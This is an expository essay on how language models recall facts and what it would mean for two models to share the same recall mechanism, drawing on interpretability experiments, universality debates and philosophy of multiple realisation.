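# What would count as the same fact-recall mechanism in two different language models

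## How a language model recalls a fact, and the claim that models do it alike

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. When the text is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable model gives the highest probability to "German". That answer comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and not from the prompt. Researchers call this fact recall. The prompt names a subject (Angela Merkel) and a relation (mother tongue), and the model completes it with the right object (German).

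The Merkel example comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), who traced such completions through two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The best-known findings about fact recall came from just a few models and may not apply to others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked whether they do. The answer depends on what "the same way" means, and understanding the possible meanings requires some knowledge of a model's parts and the experiments used to study them.

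### The parts of the network

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. A lot of the research on fact recall concerns what happens at the last subject token, which is the token that ends the subject's name ("Merkel", or the last piece of it).

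At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it twice:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention module adds, and $m$ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) module adds. The final vector is normally the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added, so it makes sense to ask how much any one part contributed.

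The attention module is the only part that carries information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the positions before it, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Information about the relation can therefore reach "Merkel" only if the relation comes before the name, as "mother tongue" does in the Merkel prompt but not in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is". The MLP module works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result.

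The model computes its prediction from the last position, here the word "is", after the last layer. Anything the network stores about Merkel and activates at her name can therefore affect the answer only if some attention head moves it to "is".

Here, a component is any named part of this machinery, whether a head, an attention module, an MLP module or a whole layer. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, usually as a direction in the space of possible vectors; "is a German politician" might be one. A circuit is a subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. "Mechanism" is a looser term. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for the organisation of activations, of the units they represent, or of the transformations applied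 to them, that together produce a behaviour. Two models could match in one of these respects and differ in the others.

### Patching and ablation

To find out which components matter for a fact, researchers usually use activation patching. They replace an internal vector with one from another run of the model and measure how the output changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing, which takes three runs on the Merkel prompt.

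1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands. The experimenter stores the vector at every position and layer and notes the probability of "German".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter damages the information about the subject. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Hochman and colleagues used a second prompt instead, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model answers "English".
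3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but, at one position and one layer, puts the stored clean vector back. The rest of the computation continues from there.

Suppose "German" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.70, which Meng and colleagues call the total effect. Restoring the one vector raised it by 0.35, which is that vector's indirect effect. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer shows where restoring helps, and averaging over many facts gives the average indirect effect for each position and layer.

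The procedure also works in the other direction, with a corrupted vector placed into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. Suppose either of two heads can supply "German" alone. Restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one doesn't remove it, because the other head still supplies it. If the model needs both heads, breaking one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. The list of components that matter can therefore depend on the direction of the patch, even within a single model.

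The components that patching finds also depend on the choice of prompts. A patch between the Merkel and Gates prompts finds components that respond differently to the two people but misses those that respond the same way to both, including any that signal that the answer should be the name of a language. To find those, the experimenter has to keep the person fixed and vary the relation.

Ablation, also called knockout, removes a component's output instead of swapping it. The experimenter sets the output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks what goes wrong. This is less precise than swapping, because zeroing a component's output removes all the information in it, including information unrelated to Merkel, such as that the text is in English.

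In an idealised model where components add their contributions to a score, the two methods can disagree about which components are important, as Khemais (2026) proved in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution on one of them, so either change can be large when the other is small.

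In an invented example, a positive score means "German", a negative score means "English", and two components each contribute +1 on the Merkel prompt and −0.5 on the Gates prompt, giving totals of +2 and −1. Copying one component's output from the Merkel run into the Gates run changes the Gates total to +0.5, so the answer flips to "German". Deleting one component instead leaves totals of +1 and −0.5, so both answers stay the same. Each component therefore looks decisive when tested by patching but dispensable when tested by ablation. This result is exact only for an idealised model in which removing one component leaves the others unchanged. In real transformers, later components respond to what earlier ones add, but that gives no reason to expect patching and ablation to agree better.

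### The three-stage account

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This large effect at the end of the subject's name, in the middle of the network, was new, whereas an effect near the end of the prompt was expected because the model produces its answer there. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

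To check the role of the MLP modules, they again restored a clean vector at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one higher up still worked. Freezing the attention modules produced no such pattern. They hypothesised that MLP modules in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and output memorised properties of it, that these add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token.

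That left open how the model picks one property out of many. Angela Merkel has a mother tongue, a profession, a party and a birthplace, and only one of these answers the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. Their main intervention, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. It shows at which layers information has to move to the last position, whereas causal tracing shows where a vector holds enough information to restore the answer.

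Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, with the effect coming from earlier layers. This order of layers was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first. Geva and colleagues combined these results with two other sets of measurements into a three-stage account.

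**Enrichment.** In the early layers, the vector at the last subject token gains information about the subject. To measure this, Geva and colleagues projected the vector onto the model's vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the updates from early MLP modules in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, reduced it by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

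**Relation.** Information about the relation passes to the last position. In the running example, the model's internal state at "is" comes to encode roughly that the answer should be a mother tongue.

**Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use that request to extract the object from the enriched subject vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention module added to the last position an update whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP module did so for 31.3% of the queries.

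Geva and colleagues go beyond Meng and colleagues by showing that attention does more than copy a finished answer. A finished answer, such as "German", would already rank at or near the top in the subject's vector. In the cases of extraction they examined, the answer's average rank there was about 1,000, and attention raised it to first. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they also found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention heads, as well as MLP modules, seem to store part of the knowledge.

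The evidence for a general pattern is good, but it is weaker for any single fact. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 queries showed no extraction by attention in the sense just given. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that reading a vector as a list of words is only an approximation, and a poor one in the early layers. Still, the account has lasted, and Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe it as the "canonical picture", which later work has refined by finding several mechanisms that add up across the subject, relation and last positions. Hochman and colleagues also start from the three stages, though they found more than one path to the same fact within a single model.

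### From one model to all of them

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are close relatives. Choe and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on other families and reported that early attention modules contributed more than MLP modules in Qwen-based models. They concluded that the mechanisms of recall can differ fundamentally. Other recent work points towards similarity. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time, where the correct object depends on a year given in the prompt. It found two parallel routes in four open-weight models, one through the last subject token and one that bypasses it. The balance between the two routes varied from query to query in the same way across the models.

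These two conclusions don't really conflict, because one is about which type of module recalls the fact and the other is about how two routes share that task. But both depend on some idea of what it means for a mechanism to recur, which usually comes from the universality hypothesis.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the best-known form of the hypothesis in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the third of three claims they called speculative, and it concerned networks that classify images. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few simple features recur across models. For example, units that respond to curves appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in design.

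Olah and colleagues also described what proper evidence for the hypothesis would look like. Researchers would have to characterise several features and show that those features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. A fur detector and a dog detector, for example, would fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to find analogous features over several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, they could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

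Later papers split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form, but not all in the same way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training, and weak universality as the claim that there are common principles to discover, but that each model implements them in features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. Their experiments on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups led them to accept the weak form and reject the strong one.

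Barez and colleagues use the same two labels. In their survey, weak universality means that models converge in their algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even if they encode these through different internal representations. Strong universality means that the representations themselves converge towards a shared canonical form.

The definitions classify recurring circuits differently, though they sound alike. Chughtai and colleagues count a recurring circuit as evidence for the strong form, because their strong form asserts that circuits recur. Barez and colleagues list recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as support for the weak form. For the strong form, they look to measures of representational similarity, which compare the vectors that two models produce for the same inputs, and they note that recent studies have found such results fragile. Chughtai and colleagues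 doubt that these measures capture what matters, because networks may learn similar features in different ways.

| What someone finds in two models | Chughtai and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same features and circuits recur | Supports strong universality | Supports weak universality |
| The same principle operates through different features and circuits | Supports weak universality only | Supports weak universality |
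| The models' vectors are similar overall, and nobody has examined the circuits | Settles little | Supports strong universality |

The survey's placement of features is a little awkward. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space. That makes it part of a representation, so a recurring feature might seem to be a small instance of representations converging. They presumably mean that two models can each have a direction for "German politician" even if their activation spaces as wholes are laid out quite differently. On that reading, they distinguish what a model computes from how its vectors encode it. Chughtai and colleagues instead distinguish a general principle from the particular features and circuits that carry it out.

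The three-stage account fits neither scheme neatly. It includes types of component and a rough order of events, which is more than a bare principle, but it doesn't specify which heads or features carry out each stage. Suppose a researcher finds all three stages in two models and claims that both recall "German" by the same mechanism. This could mean that the same features and circuits recur, that the models' representations have converged, or only that the models follow a common procedure using different features and circuits.

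## Four senses of "the same mechanism"

The labels "strong" and "weak" cover several different comparisons, four of which matter for fact recall. A pair of models can pass one and fail another. The result of each comparison also depends on the set of prompts, because two models may recall people's mother tongues in the same way but capital cities in different ways.

- Two models have the same *function* on a set of prompts if they give the same answer to every prompt in it.
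- They have the same *location* if, under a stated matching of one model's parts to the other's, the parts on which the answers depend in one model match the parts on which they depend in the other.
- They have the same *features* if, on those prompts, the activations of both models represent the same properties of the input.
- They have the same *algorithm* if both get from prompt to answer by the same sequence of steps, described at a stated level of detail.

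A researcher can match parts by layer number or by relative depth, and the choice affects whether two mechanisms count as the same. Layer 15 is about a third of the way through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL but halfway through a 30-layer model. Features are defined as properties of the input, not the directions that encode them, so a copy of a model with all its internal vectors rotated still has the same features. The answer doesn't count as a property of the input, because otherwise two models with the same features would almost automatically give the same answers.

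Interpretability researchers use "function" in two ways. In the list above, it means a whole model's input-output behaviour. It can also mean the job a single head does inside the network, such as copying "German" from the position of "Merkel" to the position of "is". "Role" is a clearer word for this second meaning. A role is one step of a procedure, so matching roles is part of matching algorithms. A copying head can play the same role in two models even if they give different answers, and two models can give identical answers without sharing any role.

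### Invented models that match in one sense only

Two hypothetical 32-layer models both complete the Merkel prompt with "German". In one, the direct model, the MLP module in layer 15 adds Merkel's mother tongue to the residual stream at her name, and an attention head in layer 25 copies it to "is". This model doesn't represent her country at all. In the other, the country model, the layer-15 MLP module adds her country, Germany, and the layer-25 head then reads the country and adds its main language.

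These two models give the same answer and rely on the same layers, but they follow different steps. Their answers will match for everyone whose mother tongue is the main language of their country, but differ for Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who grew up in Germany speaking German. The direct model outputs "German" and the country model outputs "English".

Now suppose both models represent both properties at the subject's name, but each still uses only one of them. They then have the same features but different steps. An experimenter could show this without mentioning Kissinger, by overwriting Merkel's country with France inside each model. The country model would switch to "French", while the direct model would still answer "German".

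We can just as easily construct two models with the same steps in different layers. We could insert ten layers at the start of the country model whose modules add nothing. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vectors would pass through the new layers unchanged, and the rest of the computation would happen as before, ten layers later. This padded copy has the same function, features and algorithm as the original, but its decisive MLP module is in layer 25 of 42 instead of layer 15 of 32, so its relative depth is 60% instead of 47%.

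The table gives the example that breaks each implication.

| If two models share | Same function? | Same location? | Same features? | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | – | No: padded copy | No: direct and country models | No: direct and country models |
| Location | No: Kissinger prompt | – | No: direct and country models | No: direct and country models |
| Features | No: Kissinger prompt, when both models represent both properties | No: padded copy | – | No: overwriting the country with France |
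| Algorithm | Only if the steps include the stored facts | No: padded copy | Only for properties that the steps mention | – |

Two models can give the same answers through different computations, so a match in function doesn't imply a match in anything internal. A match in location doesn't imply any of the other three, because knowing which module matters isn't enough to know what it adds. Two models can also share features without sharing a function or an algorithm, because a network can represent a property without using it.

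Sameness of algorithm is the only sense that comes close to implying any of the others, and how close depends on how the algorithm is described. Suppose someone trains a copy of the direct model on text in which Merkel's mother tongue is Polish. Like the original, the copy looks up her mother tongue and carries it to "is", but it answers "Polish". If the step is described as "look up the mother tongue", the two models share an algorithm but give different answers. If it is described as "look up the mother tongue in a table where Merkel's entry is German", they don't share an algorithm. Similarly, if two models both go through the subject's country, both must represent the country, but they may differ in everything else they represent.

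Similar training may well push real models towards several of the four kinds of sameness at once. But Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, and found that they were the same in some of these senses but not in others. The study covered 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a for loop, Wilam wrote prompts that all contained it and varied everything else, and kept the neurons that were active on every prompt. Wilam then measured the share of those neurons that did not also respond to the bare keyword outside its proper role, for example in a comment.

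The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this share, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the construct-specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that universality is a property of what models represent, not of how they organise their computation. This conclusion goes a little further than the measurement supports, since two models could devote similar shares of neurons to import statements while those neurons respond to different things about them. Still, the results are a clear case of two models agreeing moderately in how they rank the constructs while differing by a dozen layers in where the neurons are most prominent.

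### Trott's five axes

Trott (2025) divides the question differently in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which concerns what a finding about one model lets us expect of another. Neuroscientists face the same problem because no two brains are alike, and they handle it by comparing cells on several separate dimensions, such as gene expression and connectivity. Trott proposes five such axes for comparing the parts of language models.

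| Axis | What matches across models | Nearest of the four senses |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job, wherever they are | Algorithm, one role at a time |
| Positional | The parts are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Location |
| Developmental | The parts appear at the same point in training | None |
| Relational | The parts interact with other parts in the same way | Algorithm |
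| Configurational | The parts correspond to the same region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Features, loosely |

The functional axis concerns roles, so it differs from sameness of function as defined above. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests one way to test it, by checking whether knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. That test can't distinguish the direct model from the country model, because knocking out the layer-15 MLP module would stop both from answering "German", even though the module supplies a language in one and a country in the other.

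None of the four senses corresponds to the developmental axis, because that axis concerns how a mechanism arose rather than what it is. Whether two models acquired their mechanisms at the same time does not determine whether those mechanisms are the same.

The layer number in a head's position is meaningful because layers run in order, but the head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering them changes nothing, and there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job in two models.

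Trott's best candidate for a mechanism that matches on several axes is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar times in training and at similar relative depths. They work together with previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one and were the subject of Trott's own experiment.

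The experiment used Pythia, a family of English-language models whose developers released versions from many points in training. Trott took four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and nine random seeds of each. Models of the same size have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 points in training, most of them within the first 1,000 steps. Trott scored every head on each sentence by measuring the share of its attention that went from each token after the first to the token just before it, then averaging these shares. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

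Strong previous-token attention emerged at about the same point in all four sizes, around 1,000 training steps or roughly 2 billion tokens. A smooth curve based on the logarithm of the training step alone fit the strongest head's score across all seeds and sizes with $R^2 = 0.95$. Training trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. These high correlations are partly expected, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate well. The small differences in timing followed model size, with heads in larger models appearing earlier, strengthening faster and reaching higher scores.

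Position was much less regular. In the smallest model, which has only six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Across sizes, the heads showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers but little other consistency. So even a very simple mechanism can form in different layers in models that differ only in their random starting weights, which makes it risky to compare fact recall across model families by layer number. This evidence is limited, however, because Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what their output contributes to the model's predictions.

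Trott also considers the objection that the functional axis is enough by itself, because two circuits that do the same job are the same circuit. Trott accepts that it is probably the only axis strictly needed to say that two circuits implement the same function, but argues that agreement on the other axes makes the identification more convincing. That seems right about evidence, but it doesn't settle what two circuits must share to be the same.

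### The argument from purpose

Some philosophers of science doubt that this question has a single answer. Their reasons combine into an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. A mechanism has many correct descriptions, at different grains, meaning in more or less detail.
2. Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the grain.
3. Only a purpose can select one grain over the others.
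4. So no standard of sameness is correct apart from a purpose.

The argument owes most to Craver (2009), who held in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always depends partly on convention. Craver was answering philosophers who hoped that mechanisms could settle disputes about classification. On their view, psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two kinds of underlying mechanism, and merge major and minor depression if they turned out to share one kind. Onishi and Serpico (2021) explain in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that this plan works only if there is an objective way to count kinds of mechanism, and Craver saw none. A very abstract description leaves out real differences between mechanisms, while a complete one puts every mechanism in a kind of its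 own.

Fact recall fits this pattern. The description "the network turns a name into an attribute" is true of nearly any model that answers the Merkel prompt, while a list of all the weights is true of just one. The three-stage account is somewhere between these two in how many models it fits.

One can object that "grain" isn't a clear notion. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, grants that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, but asks what the corresponding series would be for the underlying biological parts. A similar problem arises for transformers. A head is a finer unit than the attention module that contains it, but a description in terms of features is neither finer nor coarser than one in terms of heads. The premise still holds if it is only that a mechanism has many correct descriptions, whether or not they all lie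 on one scale.

The claim that sameness depends on the grain of description has a long history in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that humans, birds and octopuses can all be in pain although their nervous systems differ, so pain can't be identical to any one physical state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* covers more than fifty years of dispute about it. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, attribute much of its appeal to philosophers using a coarse grain for minds and a fine grain for brains. They treated human and octopus hunger as the same because both lead to food-seeking, but counted small differences between the brains. When both are described coarsely, hunger and its brain states are each the same across the two species, and when both are described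 finely, each differs.

Biologists have a related idea, degeneracy, in which structurally different parts produce the same output. The genetic code is the textbook example, since several codons can specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* credits Gerald Edelman with extending the idea to biology in general. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, where the parts are identical copies. According to *Networked buffering*, degenerate parts respond alike in some conditions but not in others. Similarly, the direct and country models give the same answer about Merkel but different answers about Kissinger.

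Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how far degeneracy can go in a small neural circuit. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons in a lobster's stomach nervous system fire bursts in a fixed order. They simulated 20,250,000 three-neuron versions of the circuit, covering every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each of seven synapses. About 4 million of these networks (20%) produced bursts in the right order with the right gaps. Of those, 452,516 (2.2% of the total) also fell within the range of 99 real lobsters on 15 measures of timing.

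Even for behaviour, then, whether two networks count as the same depends on the grain of comparison. Nine times as many networks make "the same rhythm" by the loose criterion as by the strict one. Even the networks that met the strict criterion, and so had similar timing, differed greatly in mechanism. Across them, the strength of nearly every synapse ranged from no connection to the maximum tested. The model was simplified, but *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings from real animals have since confirmed that the same rhythm occurs with differing circuits.

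Bechtel and Mundale's diagnosis suggests the objection that perhaps the verdict seems to shift only because people mix coarse and fine grains. For example, someone might count two models' behaviour as the same because both output "German", but their mechanisms as different because the peak layers are three apart. Using a consistent grain would remove this confusion, but it wouldn't settle which grain to use, and Bechtel and Mundale accept that this depends on the purpose of the comparison.

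Lawrence Shapiro's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is harder to meet. He argues that a steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to the job. If two devices do differ in ways that matter to the job, little can be said about both except "numbingly dull" generalisations, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. On this view, a very coarse description such as "both models turn a name into an attribute" is possible but worthless. The three-stage account is better, because it predicts where and when blocking attention will stop a model from giving the right answer. How much a description predicts is a fact about the models, so not every level of detail is equally good. But this excludes only the emptiest descriptions. Elliott Sober argues in the same debate that scientists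 want both the breadth of general explanations and the depth of detailed ones, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other.

Interpretability researchers may naturally object to the last premise, that only a purpose determines how detailed a description should be. They can reply that interventions determine this, and that a description should include every difference that changes the outcome and leave out the rest. According to Onishi and Serpico, Craver answers that any detectable difference in a mechanism changes something about its behaviour, and that anyone who calls a change too small to matter is relying on their own interests.

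This is slightly too strong as a claim about neural networks. The ten empty layers of the padded copy change no output on any prompt, and neither does the numbering of heads, so interventions rule out these differences for every researcher. But most differences do affect the output. Replacing almost any head's output will shift the probability of "German" a little, perhaps from 0.800 to 0.799, so whether the head belongs to the mechanism depends on a threshold that the researcher sets. Counting only changes in the top answer gives a sharper test, but the researcher still has to decide that the top answer is what matters.

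A more refined version of the reply classifies systems by the changes that don't affect them. Chemists do something similar when they identify an unknown substance by adding one reagent after another and noting which have no effect. Onishi and Serpico doubt that this method helps with complicated systems. People differ in their allergies and many other reactions, so classifying them by every possible change would put each person in a separate kind, while classifying them by only the relevant changes would make the result depend on our interests again. Two separately trained models would also fall into separate kinds if the test included every possible patch.

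A realist can still reject all of this. *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) describes the traditional realist view, on which the universe has a mind-independent structure of kinds, and a classification is better the more closely it matches that structure. There might then be a right grain even if nobody has found it. This is hard to believe for algorithms, because everything about a computer program can be open to inspection. *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins) examines two fully specified versions of one algorithm and finds that they are equivalent in some senses and not in others. Learning more about the programs would not show which sense is the real one.

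The premises hold with minor qualifications. A few differences never matter and a few descriptions are too empty to use, but the choice among the remaining descriptions depends on the purpose. Onishi and Serpico argue that this dependence on interests leads to pluralism, not relativism, because once someone has fixed a purpose, the facts determine which classification serves it. An engineer who wants to change what a model says about Merkel by editing one layer needs to know the location. The engineer would group the direct and country models together and keep the country model's padded copy separate, because it needs the edit ten layers later. Someone who wants to predict what the models will say about Kissinger needs to know the algorithm, and would group the country model with its padded copy and keep the direct model separate.

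## Sameness of function

Separately trained models almost never give identical answers across a broad set of factual prompts, because each has learned facts that the other hasn't. People who say that two models behave alike usually mean something weaker. They may mean that the models give the same answers about facts both have learned, that they make the same mistakes, or that their accuracy follows the same general law.

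### Models that know different facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how much models' knowledge overlaps on obscure subjects. They tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion weights, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. For each pair of models from different families, they divided the number of facts that both knew by the number that at least one knew. This overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.61. The same calculation for unknown facts gave 0.75 to 0.91.

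Chance explains much of that contrast. Every model failed on most of the questions, so any two sets of unknown facts would overlap heavily by chance. The sets of known facts overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as chance would predict, and the sets of unknown facts only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. Still, two models that know different facts can't have the same function on the whole set of questions.

If an experimenter tests only facts that both models know, the models will agree on every question with one right answer because the questions were chosen that way. It still makes sense to study mechanisms on these facts, since a recall mechanism can be observed only when the model recalls the fact. But shared facts are unusual. *LLMpedia* (2026) had three models write encyclopedias from memory, and only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. Wikipedia covered 94% of the shared subjects, compared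 with 71 to 72% of the models' own. A mechanism found on shared facts may therefore apply only to well-documented subjects, and in the Pythia models the circuits do change between easy and hard facts.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how the experimenter asks. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying the first token of the answer raised accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 77.0% to 89.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.9% to 52.5% for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B. Some of this gain may come from the hint ruling out other answers rather than helping the model recall a fact it had stored.

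A more useful definition separates the facts a model stores from how it uses them. If $K$ is a model's store of facts, its answer to a prompt $x$ can be written as $R(K, x)$. Two models with different stores have the same recall function if $R$ is the same for both, meaning that they would give the same answers if they had the same store. The direct model and its copy that learned that Merkel's mother tongue is Polish meet this definition, although they give different answers.

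Researchers can't simply swap the stores of two trained models, but they can teach both models the same new facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. In every family, the models could judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the right answer themselves. After retraining on different answers, the models produced the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. The eight models therefore respond to changes in their stores in broadly similar ways. This is weak evidence that $R$ is the same, because many kinds of network could be better at recognising an answer than at producing it.

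### Shared mistakes

When two models both answer "German" about Merkel, the fact that the answer is true is enough to explain why they agree. The truth can't explain a shared mistake, so a shared mistake might reveal more about the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice. In a second set of results, from 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

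Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors shared by models from different companies. It lists training biases, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes. On one question, all four models chose D when the answer key listed B.

Two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer by coincidence when the question is open-ended and the fact is obscure, since a wrong founding year could be any of hundreds. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used matching wrong answers on such facts to distinguish models that share weights from models that a company had retrained from scratch. Shared weights are the best case for inferring a shared mechanism from behaviour, because two models with nearly the same weights will usually have nearly the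 same internals. The inference is much weaker without common ancestry, because two models can repeat the same popular error from the web while storing it in different places. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) warn in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that identical outputs can come from distinct internal paths.

### A law that relates recall to size and frequency

Models might also share a function in a looser sense, if the same formula predicts how well each of them recalls facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for such a formula using scholarly references. They asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and scored the results from 0 to 1 by whether the works existed, had correct details and suited the topic. Their main analysis covered 16 dense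 models, meaning models that use all their weights for every token, with 1 to 405 billion weights. The models came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The formula they fitted is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number of works stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers couldn't see. By this formula, a model with 8 billion weights scores about 0.25 on a topic with a million works. A model with 70 billion scores about 0.57 on that topic, and falls to 0.25 on a topic with only a thousand.

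Size and frequency together accounted for about 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2$ = 0.599), and size alone accounted for 42%. Within single families, a line based on size alone fitted the models' average scores with an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.94, but each family had only three to six models, and it's easy to fit a line closely to so few points. Llama models did better than the general trend, Gemma and Qwen models did worse, and models of equal size differed by up to 0.23 in quality.

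The regularity is real but provides little information about the models' internals. It doesn't even determine which facts a model can recall, since two models could both score 0.5 by recalling different references. Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts interfere with each other. On this account, more training examples would strengthen a fact's signal, and more weights would reduce the interference. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but don't rule out others. The study is also correlational and covers only one kind of fact.

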